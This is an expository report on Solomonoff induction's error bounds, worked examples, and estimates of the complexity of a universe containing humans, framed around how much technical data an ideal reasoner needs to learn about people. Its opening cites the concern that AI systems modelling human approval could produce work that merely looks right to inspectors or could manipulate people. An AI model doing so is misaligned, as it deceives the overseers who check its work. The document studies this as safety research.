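# Solomonoff's error bound and how much evidence an ideal reasoner needs to learn about humans

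## The question and the ideal predictor

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next item in a sequence of data. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight for shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s. Nobody can run the method exactly because it requires unlimited computation, but theorists use it as a benchmark for how much a reasoner without computational limits could learn from given data.

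Suppose engineers train an AI system only on technical data (mathematics, science, engineering and code) chosen so as not to describe people. People still wrote the proofs, picked the problems and named the variables. How much of this material would even a perfect reasoner need to learn something about the people who wrote it?

The question arises from proposals to build AI systems that have no model of human beings. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives several reasons for wanting such systems. Two are that a system with a good model of human approval can produce work that merely looks right to its inspectors, and that knowledge of human psychology makes manipulation easier. The essay also acknowledges that even abstract puzzles leak a little information about whoever designed them. In this report, a *restricted system* is one that its makers train and use only on technical data. The *ideal inferrer*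 is a reasoner that applies Solomonoff induction exactly, with unlimited computation.

### Bits, programs and the length of a description

A bit is a 0 or a 1. A string of ten bits can take 1,024 values. Any text, picture or table of measurements can be encoded as a string of bits, so learning from data can be treated as predicting how a string continues. Solomonoff (1964) held in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* that almost all problems of induction fit this form.

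A program is also a string of bits that makes a computer carry out a procedure. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other such machine when given a description of it as input. A laptop with unlimited memory would be universal. To measure the length of programs, a theorist must first choose one universal computer, the *reference machine*, and write all programs in its language.

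The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates it with two 1,000-digit numbers. One is all 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so the program has to contain the digits themselves, which take about 3,320 bits.

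Most strings are of the second kind. There are $2^n$ strings of n bits but only $2^n - 1$ shorter strings, so at least one string of every length has no shorter program. The same count shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A learner can hope to succeed only because the data people encounter are far more compressible than a typical string.

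The *conditional complexity* K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as an extra input. If y is a long passage that also occurs somewhere in x, a short program can find and copy it, so K(y|x) is small even if K(y) is large. K(y|x) is about the same as K(y) when x has no bearing on y.

All these lengths depend on the reference machine, but the difference between any two given machines is bounded. If machine A can imitate machine B using an interpreter 1,000 bits long, then no string is more than 1,000 bits more complex on A than on B, because A can run the interpreter followed by B's program. However, the interpreter can be any length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that for any one string, one can choose two machines that make the difference in complexity as large as one likes. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that such machines are contrived,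 with the string more or less built in, and that one should use a "natural" machine. They admit that no rigorous definition of a natural machine exists.

### Hypotheses as programs

In this setting, a hypothesis is a program that takes the symbols so far and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. For example, the hypothesis "this is a fair coin" returns one half for heads regardless of earlier flips. For a deck of cards in a known order, the right hypothesis gives probability 1 to the next card in that order. The true process behind the data is called the *environment*, written μ, and may itself be random. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment's probabilities.

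K(μ) can be very small even when the data are very complex. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly produce a string that no short program can generate, but a very short program can assign probability one half to heads on every toss. The learner has to discover only this rule, not a program that generates the string.

The learner starts with a weight on each hypothesis and revises the weights by Bayes' rule, which is short enough to put in a sentence: multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the symbol that arrived, then divide all the weights by their total so that they again sum to one. In symbols, if hypothesis i has weight $w_i$ and gave the new symbol probability $p_i$, then

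$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}.$$

The denominator is also the learner's own forecast, since it is the weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities. The learner therefore predicts using all the hypotheses and never has to choose one. Hypotheses that keep assigning low probability to what happens lose weight in the average.

Bayes' rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to include or what weights to start from. Solomonoff included every computable hypothesis and weighted each by the length of its program, giving shorter programs more weight.

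### The universal predictor

Write ν(x) for the probability that hypothesis ν gives to a whole string x. The *universal predictor* M is the weighted sum

$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where ν runs over every hypothesis that a program can compute, together with some that a program can only approximate from below. To predict whether y will follow x, the ideal inferrer takes the ratio M(xy)/M(x).

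Part of the reason for weighting each program by $2^{-\text{length}}$ is arithmetic. There are infinitely many hypotheses, and equal weights on all of them cannot add up to one, so the weights have to shrink. A programming language can guarantee that no program is the beginning of another. The sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all programs then never exceeds one, which makes these weights a legitimate starting point.

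A second reason comes from coin tosses. Suppose someone feeds the reference machine random bits, one toss at a time. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of n bits is $2^{-n}$, and the chance that the machine's output begins with x is the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all the minimal programs that produce x. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that this sum agrees with the weighted mixture up to a constant factor, even though the sum covers only programs that print definite strings and the mixture also includes random processes. They also derive the sum from a principle of indifference, by giving equal weight to all inputs of some large length ℓ. A program of n bits begins $2^{\ell-n}$ of these inputs, so its share of the total is $2^{-n}$. A 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one, without any assumption that simple explanations are better.

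Sterkenburg is not persuaded that this justifies a preference for simplicity. He notes that many other random sources could replace the fair coin and yield the same family of predictors, and that M is provably reliable only because every computable hypothesis has some positive weight. The objection looks sound as a point about Occam's razor, but it has less force for the question about technical data. The ideal inferrer needs a hypothesis to have positive weight to learn it at all, but how much data it needs depends on the size of that weight, which on a given reference machine depends on the length of the hypothesis's program.

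Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. They add weight to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than one. The usual remedy is to normalise the two probabilities by dividing each by their sum, which preserves their ratio. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, note that the normalised version predicts just as well.

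The other feature, which has no remedy, is that no program computes M. One can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-\text{length}}$ to a running total whenever one of them finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far it still has to go, because a short program that has printed nothing for a year may still print x. Later proofs established that no other computable method can match what M does either.

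### Where the idea came from

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he also discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to base probability on logic alone. He spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), he proposed there that continuing a sequence was a kind of problem that his colleague John McCarthy's general scheme for stating mathematical problems did not cover. His first report on the theory, in November 1960, gave a passage of English text and a long mathematical derivation as examples of such sequences.

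Solomonoff's 1964 papers set out four models of induction, and he warned in the abstract that they came with "few rigorous results". One problem was that he had initially given each string of n bits a weight of $2^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ such strings, so the weights for each length add up to one, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. In the 1960 report he patched this with an extra factor that shrank as strings grew longer.

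Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, produced the clean version. He eliminated the infinite sum by using machines that read their input bit by bit and never erase what they have printed. In his 1971 Moscow dissertation, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), he proved that the wider class of distributions, those that programs can approximate from below, contains a universal one. For any other distribution in the class, there is a constant C such that C times the universal probability of each string is at least the probability the other distribution gives it. He also remarked that no computable distribution has this property even among the computable ones, which was one of his reasons for moving to the wider class. Solomonoff welcomed the new framework but disliked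 probabilities that summed to less than one, and he had a long technical argument with Levin in favour of normalising them.

Solomonoff was the first to find the complexity measure now named after Kolmogorov, as a by-product of his search for a prior. Kolmogorov arrived at it independently in 1963–64 and began to cite Solomonoff in 1968. According to Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning*, Solomonoff's search produced a single distribution that can replace any computable prior in Bayes' rule and give almost the same predictions.

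### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose that only four hypotheses exist, and that on some reference machine their shortest programs have these lengths:

- 2 bits: every symbol is 0.
- 3 bits: each symbol is the toss of a fair coin.
- 5 bits: the symbols alternate, 0 then 1.
- 5 bits: the block 011 repeats.

The starting weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32. They add up to 14/32, which is less than 1 because the toy example leaves out all the other programs that would share the remaining weight. Dividing each by this total gives 0.571, 0.286, 0.071 and 0.071.

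The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 arrives one symbol at a time. Three of the hypotheses gave the first 0 probability 1, and the coin gave it one half. Multiplying the relative weights 8, 4, 1 and 1 by these probabilities gives 8, 2, 1 and 1, which total 12. The mixture had therefore given the 0 a probability of 12/14, or 0.857, and the new weights are 8/12, 2/12, 1/12 and 1/12. The remaining steps work the same way. The last column shows the probability the mixture gave to the symbol that came next.

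| Seen so far | All 0s (2 bits) | Fair coin (3 bits) | Alternating (5 bits) | Repeating 011 (5 bits) | Forecast for the symbol that came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.857 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 010 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.833 |
| 0101 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 01010 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.889 | 0 | 0.944 |
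| 010101 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0 | |

The worst forecast comes at the second symbol, which rules out the favourite hypothesis. The third symbol rules out the repeating block, leaving only the coin and the alternating rule. No sequence can rule out the coin, because a coin could produce any sequence, but it loses probability to the alternating rule with each further symbol.

The programs' lengths determine how soon the alternating program outweighs the coin program. The alternating program is two bits longer, so it starts with a quarter of the coin program's weight. Its relative weight doubles with each symbol that it predicts with certainty and the coin program predicts with probability one half. The two weights are equal after two such symbols, and the alternating program has more weight from the third. A program 1,000 bits longer than the coin program would need 1,000 such symbols to reach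 equal weight.

That rate holds only when the hypotheses make different predictions. The all-0s rule and the alternating rule made the same prediction for the first symbol, so the ratio between their weights stayed at eight to one. If their predictions had also matched on every later symbol, the ratio would never have changed.

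## Solomonoff's bound and what it counts

In the four-hypothesis example, the alternating rule started with little weight and overtook the coin within a few symbols. Solomonoff proved a general result of this kind in 1978. Suppose M predicts an endless sequence of 0s and 1s produced by an environment μ that some program can compute. M's error at each step is the squared difference between its probability for a 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of these errors is finite, at most about 0.35 times K(μ), the environment's complexity in bits.

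The proof is short. Following it step by step helps distinguish the several bounds that people quote under Solomonoff's name, which come from different points in the argument.

### From starting weight to surprise

M is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and no term is negative. One of the hypotheses is the true environment, whose term is $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. Leaving out all the other terms can only make the sum smaller, so for every string x

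$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

If K(μ) is 10 bits, for example, M gives every string at least 1/1,024 of the probability that μ gives it. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, call this lower bound the most important property of a mixture. Defining M through coin tosses instead of as a weighted sum changes the bound's exponent by a constant that doesn't depend on the string x.

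The *surprise* of a symbol is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it. A symbol with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise and a symbol with probability 1/1,024 carries ten. If the predictor was certain and right, the surprise is zero. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides of the inequality gives

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu).$$

M's total surprise is therefore at most K(μ) bits more than that of a predictor that uses the true environment μ, however long the data are. Sterkenburg derives the same result for any weighted mixture, whose total surprise exceeds that of any one member by at most minus the logarithm of that member's starting weight. The bound holds on every sequence, even one that μ would almost never produce.

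In the toy example, the alternating rule started with a weight of 1/14, so the mixture's total surprise can exceed the rule's by at most $\log_2 14$, or 3.81 bits. The rule predicted every symbol with certainty, so its total surprise was zero. The mixture's six forecasts multiply to 0.076, which makes 3.72 bits of surprise, two of them from the bad forecast at the second symbol. If the alternation goes on forever, all later forecasts together can add at most 0.09 bits, so the mixture can never again give the next symbol a probability below 0.94.

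The bound depends on the reference machine through K(μ), and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a poor choice of machine can make the bound arbitrarily large. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, regards this dependence as useful because a researcher can build prior knowledge into the machine as definitions with short codes, which shortens the program for μ.

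### From surprise to squared error

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each taken given the symbols before it. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the excess surprise splits into one contribution per step:

$$\log_2\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{M(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\le K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before step t. Some contributions can be negative, because M will sometimes happen to give the symbol that arrives a higher probability than μ did. The expected contribution, however, is never negative. Weighted by the true probabilities, it is the *relative entropy* between μ and M at that step, which is zero if they agree and positive if they don't. Over the whole sequence, the expected relative entropies add up to at most K(μ) bits.

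The remaining step is to compare relative entropy with squared error. Let y be the true probability that the next symbol is 1, and z the probability that M gives. In natural logarithms, where one bit equals ln 2 ≈ 0.693 units,

$$y\ln\frac{y}{z}+(1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}\;\ge\;2(y-z)^2.$$

Both sides are zero when z equals y. As z moves, the left side changes at the rate $(z-y)/(z(1-z))$ and the right side at the rate $4(z-y)$. Since $z(1-z)$ is never more than 1/4, the left side grows at least as fast as the right whichever way z moves, so the inequality always holds. Adding up all the steps and dividing by two gives Solomonoff's theorem:

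$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le \tfrac12\,K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

This argument works only if M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to one, so Solomonoff used the normalised version of M. Normalising never lowers the probability of a string, so the inequality at the start of the proof still holds. According to Solomonoff, Peter Gács later proved the theorem for the unnormalised version too.

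Many authors give the bound as K(μ) ln 2, without the factor of one half, because they add the squared gaps for both symbols, 0 and 1. With only two symbols, the gaps are equal in size. If M gives 1 a probability that is 0.1 too high, it gives 0 a probability that is 0.1 too low. The sum over both symbols is therefore exactly twice Solomonoff's sum, and its bound is twice as large. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, write the one-symbol version as k ln √2, which equals half of k ln 2. With three or more symbols, the gaps can all differ, but Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows that the sum over all symbols is still at most K(μ) ln 2 for any finite alphabet.

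The theorem on squared error bounds an average over the sequences that μ might produce, whereas the inequality for total surprise holds on each one. The difference matters because, as Chernov and colleagues point out, there can be random sequences on which M's probabilities oscillate around the true ones forever, although the chance of meeting such a sequence is zero.

Hutter shows that the environment doesn't have to be exactly computable, as long as some hypothesis in the mixture stays close to it. If that hypothesis has a 1,000-bit program and its total expected surprise never exceeds the true environment's by more than 50 bits, then M's total expected surprise never exceeds the true environment's by more than 1,050 bits.

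### Counting wrong guesses

Squared error is an awkward unit, and most people would rather know how often the predictor is wrong. Suppose it always predicts that the next symbol will be the one to which M gives the highest probability.

In a deterministic environment, μ gives probability 1 to the sequence that occurs, so its surprise is zero. All of M's surprise is therefore excess, which is at most K(μ) bits. When M guesses wrong, it has given the correct symbol a probability no higher than that of the symbol it guessed, and so no higher than 1/2. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit of surprise, so M makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses over an infinite sequence.

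A predictor that picks its guess at random according to M's probabilities has a slightly different bound. Its expected number of wrong guesses is the sum of the probabilities that M gave to incorrect symbols. Chernov and colleagues show that this sum is at most K(μ) ln 2. The figure is lower because the two predictors have different worst cases, so it doesn't mean that guessing at random is better on a given sequence.

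In a noisy environment, the quantity to bound is the number of extra wrong guesses, compared with a predictor that knows μ and always guesses the more likely symbol. The total number of wrong guesses can't be bounded, because even someone who knows that a coin is fair will keep guessing wrong half the time.

Solomonoff's theorem does not settle how large that number is. Hutter (2001), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes a case that the theorem leaves open. The informed predictor's chance of a mistake might fall like $1/n^2$ and M's like $1/n$. The squared gaps would then have a finite sum, as the theorem requires, and the informed predictor would make finitely many mistakes in expectation, but M would make infinitely many. Hutter ruled this out with a direct bound. Write $E_\mu$ for the expected number of wrong guesses that the informed predictor makes in the first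 n steps, $E_M$ for the number that M's favourite guesses produce, and H for the expected excess surprise in natural units, which is at most about K(μ) ln 2. Then

$$E_M-E_\mu\;\le\;H+\sqrt{4E_\mu H+H^2}.$$

The proof compares the two predictors at a single step. M's guess can differ from the informed guess only if M's probability and the true one lie on opposite sides of 1/2, and any such difference in probability adds to the relative entropy. Hutter first proves an inequality that is linear in $E_\mu$ and H and has an adjustable constant. Optimizing that constant gives the square root.

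If the informed predictor never errs, the formula reduces to 2H, or about 1.4 K(μ), which is the figure *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives for computable sequences. Counting one bit per mistake gives a tighter bound of K(μ). The formula is more useful when $E_\mu$ keeps growing, because the number of extra mistakes then grows no faster than the square root of $E_\mu$, and the ratio between the two predictors' mistakes approaches one.

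### The figures for an environment of 1,000 bits

Nobody can compute K(μ) in general, but the length of any program for μ is an upper limit on it. Suppose K(μ) is 1,000 bits, and ignore the small constants that depend on the definition of M.

If the environment is deterministic, M's favourite guess is wrong at most 1,000 times. This holds with certainty and for all time.

If the environment is noisy, the expected total squared error for one symbol is at most 500 × 0.693, or about 347. Each step at which M's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 34,700. The two-symbol bound of 693 gives the same answer if the errors for both symbols are counted, since each such step then adds more than 0.02. Mixing the two conventions gives a figure that is off by a factor of two.

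The limit on the number of inaccurate steps rises quickly as the standard of accuracy gets stricter. For steps that are off by more than 0.01, it is about 3.5 million. These limits apply to the expected number of steps, so an unlucky sequence can exceed them. By an argument from Hutter, the chance of more than 3.47 million steps being off by more than 0.1 is below one in a hundred.

For wrong guesses in a noisy environment, the limit depends on how many mistakes are unavoidable:

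| Wrong guesses by a predictor that knows μ | Most extra wrong guesses for M | Extra as a share of the unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 (by the one-bit argument) | |
| 10,000 | about 6,000 | 60% |
| 100,000 | about 17,400 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | about 53,400 | 5% |

These limits allow for environments in which the true probabilities are close to 1/2, where a tiny error in M's probability can change its prediction. If the true probabilities always stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2, the number of extra mistakes is finite even over an infinite sequence. Hutter bounds it by K(μ) ln 2 divided by the square of that distance. When the more likely symbol always has a probability of at least 2/3, the distance is 1/6 and the limit is about 25,000 extra mistakes, which is lower than the limit in the last row of the table.

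### Why no predictor can guarantee much less

For binary data, no method can guarantee far fewer than K mistakes. Given any rule for guessing the next symbol, we can make it wrong n times in a row by always writing the symbol it did not guess. After those n steps, we complete the sequence with zeros forever.

Hutter uses this argument to show that the limit on mistakes is sharp for a finite set of equally weighted hypotheses. The same argument works for K almost unchanged. For any first n symbols, a program can print the whole sequence by listing them, marking where the list ends and then printing zeros. The program's length is n bits plus a term that grows logarithmically with n. So every predictor, including M, makes 1,000 wrong guesses on some sequence whose complexity is slightly more than 1,000 bits.

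Chernov and colleagues explain the same limit in terms of information. A binary symbol can reveal at most one bit about the environment, and a predictor can't be reliable until it has in effect learned which environment it is in.

In noisy environments, it may still be possible to tighten the bound. Hutter considers a sequence of slightly biased coins, one for each step, where each hypothesis specifies a different pattern of biases. He shows that for every predictor, there is some pattern on which it makes at least half as many extra mistakes as his formula allows. He couldn't determine whether the remaining factor of two is necessary.

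These results concern the worst environment of a given complexity, and a typical one can be far easier to predict, especially when the alphabet is large. In an example from Chernov and colleagues, each symbol is a whole picture of 512 by 512 pixels in 24-bit colour, and the environment shows the same picture forever. If the picture has no pattern, K(μ) is about 6.3 million bits, so the general bound allows about that many mistakes. Any sensible predictor would learn to expect the picture after seeing it once or a few times, and they prove this for M with a bound that takes account of what it has already seen. They also explain that the general bound can't simply be divided by the number of bits per symbol, because an environment with a huge alphabet might only ever use two of its symbols.

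### When the errors come, and after how much data

The picture example shows that one mistake can carry millions of bits of surprise. The predictor in that example also learns almost immediately, which the theorem doesn't guarantee, because the bound limits the total error but not how late the errors can happen.

A clear example is a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever, which Chernov and colleagues use for a related purpose. To specify the sequence, a program needs only the number l and a few fixed instructions. If l is an arbitrary number near a trillion, it takes about 40 bits to write, plus some more to mark where it ends, and the instructions take a few more. M correctly predicts about a trillion zeros. At the switch, it gives the first 1 a probability of roughly $2^{-K(l)}$ or less, so the surprise at that step is about K(l) bits. That is nearly all the surprise the bound allows,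 so M soon predicts ones with confidence.

In this example, the predictor makes one serious mistake and incurs roughly 50 bits of surprise in a trillion observations. The theorem limits the mistakes and the surprise but not the number of observations, and l can be far larger without making K(μ) much larger. A program of well under 1,000 bits can specify more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe. The largest l that a program of k bits can specify grows faster than any computable function of k, so no computable formula can convert K(μ) into a maximum waiting time.

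M isn't slow to learn in this example, because the data before the switch are exactly what an endless run of zeros would produce, and no method could tell the two sequences apart at that stage.

Even specialists describe the result in ways that blur this. Chernov and colleagues acknowledge that they will sometimes loosely treat the total excess surprise as a number of prediction errors. Rathmanner and Hutter write that M can predict the next symbol of any deterministic computable sequence with high probability after "a relatively short initial segment". In the example of the zeros and ones, that is false at the switch unless the initial segment includes the switch, and such a segment may be a trillion symbols long. They add a page later that total bounds give no guarantee about the nth prediction in particular.

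Because the total is finite, steps where the error is far above 1/n make up a vanishing fraction of the sequence. Such steps can still occur, although Solomonoff reasons from the finite total that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n. After n ones in a row, M's probability for a zero is about $2^{-K(n)}$, according to Rathmanner and Hutter. K(n) is small when n is a number with a short description, such as ten to the power of a thousand, so at such a step the probability jumps far above 1/n and then falls back.

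Solomonoff gives an example closer to the question about technical data. Someone asks a system many questions about algebra until its errors are small, then starts asking about linguistics. Nobody would expect the errors to stay small. The theorem allows for this because μ has to describe the source of all the questions and answers, and a source that covers both subjects needs a longer program than one that covers algebra alone. A system can predict algebra accurately for a long time and still have learned nothing about linguistics. Likewise, the number of files a restricted system has read is a poor guide to what it could have inferred about their authors. Two hypotheses about the authors keep the same relative weights through a million files if they predict each file equally well, and a single revealing comment might then separate the hypotheses by 20 bits.

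Noise also makes the amount of data needed differ from the number of bits, in a more regular way. Hutter describes a game with two dice. One has four black faces and two white, and the other has two black and four white. A dealer chooses which to throw by a fixed rule that the player doesn't know. Each bet costs $3, and a correct guess of the colour returns $5. Someone who knew the rule would guess right two times in three and make about 33 cents a round on average. A player who relies on M can expect to be in profit after at most about 229 rounds for each bit of K(μ), or 229,000 rounds if the dealer's rule and the dice take 1,000 bits to describe.

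Hutter explains informally why the number is so large. The player is trying to detect an advantage of a third of a dollar in outcomes that vary over a range of five dollars, a ratio of 1 to 15. Detecting a signal that weak takes on the order of 15 squared, or 225, repetitions, and the player has to do this for every bit of the rule. Hutter admits that he has no proper argument for identifying the signal with the average profit, but the calculation correctly shows how the number of rounds depends on the advantage. Halving the advantage would roughly quadruple the number of rounds, while K(μ) would stay almost the same. The 229,000 rounds are an upper limit, so a player using M might turn a profit sooner.

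## How complex is a world with humans in it

A 1,000-bit environment keeps the arithmetic simple, but the process that produces technical data includes people. The length of any program that gives the data the right probabilities is an upper limit on K(μ), the complexity of that process. One such program would simulate the universe, find the Earth and print the data.

According to Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), a complete description of this kind has to specify the initial conditions, the laws by which the universe evolves, the observer's location, the outcomes of any random events, and the limits of what the observer can perceive.

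### Laws, starting conditions and location

Hutter takes the laws to be the standard model of particle physics plus gravity. Chemistry and biology follow from these, so they need no extra laws. The equations fit on one line, and twenty or so measured constants bring the total to about a page. Definitions of the symbols take a second page, and the underlying mathematics, from sets to complex numbers, takes a third. He estimates that a simulation written in C would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 characters (160,000 bits), and that the shortest program might be a tenth as long, at 16,000 bits. He calls these numbers a quick rule-of-thumb guess and warns that the axioms are probably inconsistent as they stand.

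The starting conditions could take very few bits to describe. Cosmologists usually model the density of the early universe as a random field with the same statistics in every place and direction. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, points out that a single function then describes the whole field, by giving the correlation between the densities at two points a given distance apart. If the function has a simple formula, a short program can compute it. However, the formula covers every pattern of fluctuations that could have occurred, and doesn't pick out the one the galaxies grew from.

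Specifying a location also takes few bits. Picking one item from a list of N takes about log₂ N bits. Hutter puts the number of stars that have ever existed at very roughly $3\times10^{22}$, so if the program sorts them by date of formation, specifying the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from the eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, about as much as 14 characters of plain text. Using coordinates to single out one cubic metre of the observable universe and one second since the Big Bang takes more, about 330 bits.

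But a program can look up the Sun in a list of stars only after it has produced the list. If chance plays a part, the laws of nature don't determine which stars form, which mutations spread, which languages survive or which symbol mathematicians adopt for equality. A *contingent fact* is one that these laws don't determine and that depends on how history happened to go.

The contingent facts about humans could easily take more bits to describe than the laws, though nobody has counted them all. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so writing it out plainly takes about six billion bits. A good description would be shorter, since the genome contains many repeats and natural selection made some sequences far more likely than others. But even a description a thousand times shorter would take six million bits, compared with 16,000 to 160,000 for the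 laws.

### A simple universe with complicated branches

Tegmark argues that none of these facts adds to the complexity of the universe as a whole. He relies on the "no-collapse" version of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of a single quantum state.

He assumes that this state was simple shortly after the Big Bang. The uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly uniform universe, so the state was a superposition of many slightly different arrangements of matter. Gravity magnified the differences, so there is now a branch in which the Earth formed here and another in which it formed a metre further north. Observers perceive only one branch because they constantly interact with their surroundings. But the overall state follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic, so a program that contains the equation and the initial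 state describes every later state.

Tegmark gives the example of an experimenter, Angélica, who measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to come out up or down, and writes a 1 or a 0 for each. The overall state then contains all $2^n$ possible records, and a short program describes it. In each branch, though, a copy of Angélica has just one record of n random-looking digits, which takes about n bits to describe. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which criticises Tegmark's claim that many universes are more economical than one, describes a similar example of his with whole numbers. An arbitrary integer k takes about log₂ k bits to write, but a program that lists all the integers needs only a few instructions.

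Tegmark acknowledges that the argument depends on measurements not really selecting one outcome at random. If they did, each spin measurement would add one bit to the universe itself. Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, adds that the branches must also stay completely separate, because correlations between them could hold an enormous amount of information. He also argues that the only information relevant to physics is what observers find within their own branch.

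This dispute makes no difference to the total for a predictor, because all its data come from one branch. A 16,000-bit program for the overall state can't print Angélica's sheet without a specification of her branch, which takes n bits.

Hutter gives an extreme example of the same trade-off, in which all the whole numbers are written in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A tiny program prints this string, and every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including a complete digital record of the universe. But the record's position in the string takes as many bits to write as the record itself. A theory can make its laws simpler by including more possibilities, but it then needs more bits to specify a location among them.

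### Why a small K(μ) does not mean foresight

The program can avoid listing the accidents if it treats them as random. It gives each one its true probability and leaves the outcome open, so K(μ) stays near 16,000 bits no matter how many accidents occur. Even after gathering 16,000 bits of evidence to identify this program, the ideal inferrer could not work out human history from the program alone, because the program doesn't specify how the accidents turned out.

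That conclusion rests on a misreading of the theorem. With K(μ) at 16,000 bits, the theorem limits M's total expected squared error to about 5,500, but this error is measured against the true probabilities rather than the outcomes. If a contingent fact is settled by a fair coin toss, a forecast of one half has no error. An ideal inferrer could therefore have the laws of physics exactly right and still give even odds on that fact until it sees evidence.

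The earlier inequality for surprise includes both the cost of learning the environment and the surprise that remains for a predictor that already knows it:

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;K(\mu)\;-\;\log_2\mu(x).$$

Hutter uses the sum on the right to compare theories that involve chance, and notes that for quantum theories the second term is huge. Suppose history contains a million fair accidents and the data record all of them. The program can leave the accidents to chance or list their outcomes, which gives two ways to do the accounts:

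| Treatment of the accidents | K(μ) in bits | Surprise that remains when μ is known | Limit on M's total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to chance | 16,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,016,000 |
| Listed in the program | about 1,016,000 | 0 | about 1,016,000 |

The totals differ only by the few dozen bits that the second program uses to mark where its list ends. The inequality holds for every hypothesis in the mixture, so the ideal inferrer doesn't need to know whether history was random.

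M makes the same predictions whether or not the program lists the accidents, but the limits on squared error differ because the error is measured against different targets. If the program lists the accidents, the "true" probability of each actual outcome is 1. Giving that outcome a probability of one half then counts as a squared error of 0.25, and a million such errors come to 250,000. That total is within the theorem's limit, which rises from about 5,500 to about 352,000 when the program includes the list.

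M's total surprise is very unlikely to be much less than the million bits. The average of the ratio M(x)/μ(x) over the sequences that μ might produce is at most 1, because weighting each ratio by μ(x) cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of M(x) over those sequences, which is at most 1. The ratio therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 1,024, so M's surprise is ten or more bits below that of the true environment in at most about one in a thousand histories. The same argument applies to any other predictor.

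The million bits would disappear if a short program generated the accidents that look random. Hutter considers a string of 0s and 1s that passes for coin tosses but is the binary expansion of π. Once the string is long enough, a program that computes π overtakes the coin program, as the alternating rule did in the four-hypothesis example. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that all apparent randomness in physics comes from a short program in this way. If he is right, the table has a third row, with about 16,000 bits in total, and M would eventually predict the accidents themselves. Tegmark notes that such a program's running time, however long, does not count towards its length. There is no known evidence for such a generator, and in standard quantum theory the outcomes are random.

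Only accidents that affect the data add to M's surprise. The environment's probability for a set of files is a sum over every history that could have produced them, so the decay of an atom on a distant planet adds nothing if it leaves no trace in the files. An accident that leaves many traces adds its full amount only once. If a committee tossed a coin to choose between two notations, and a million later files use the chosen one, the coin toss adds one bit when the notation first appears and very little afterwards.

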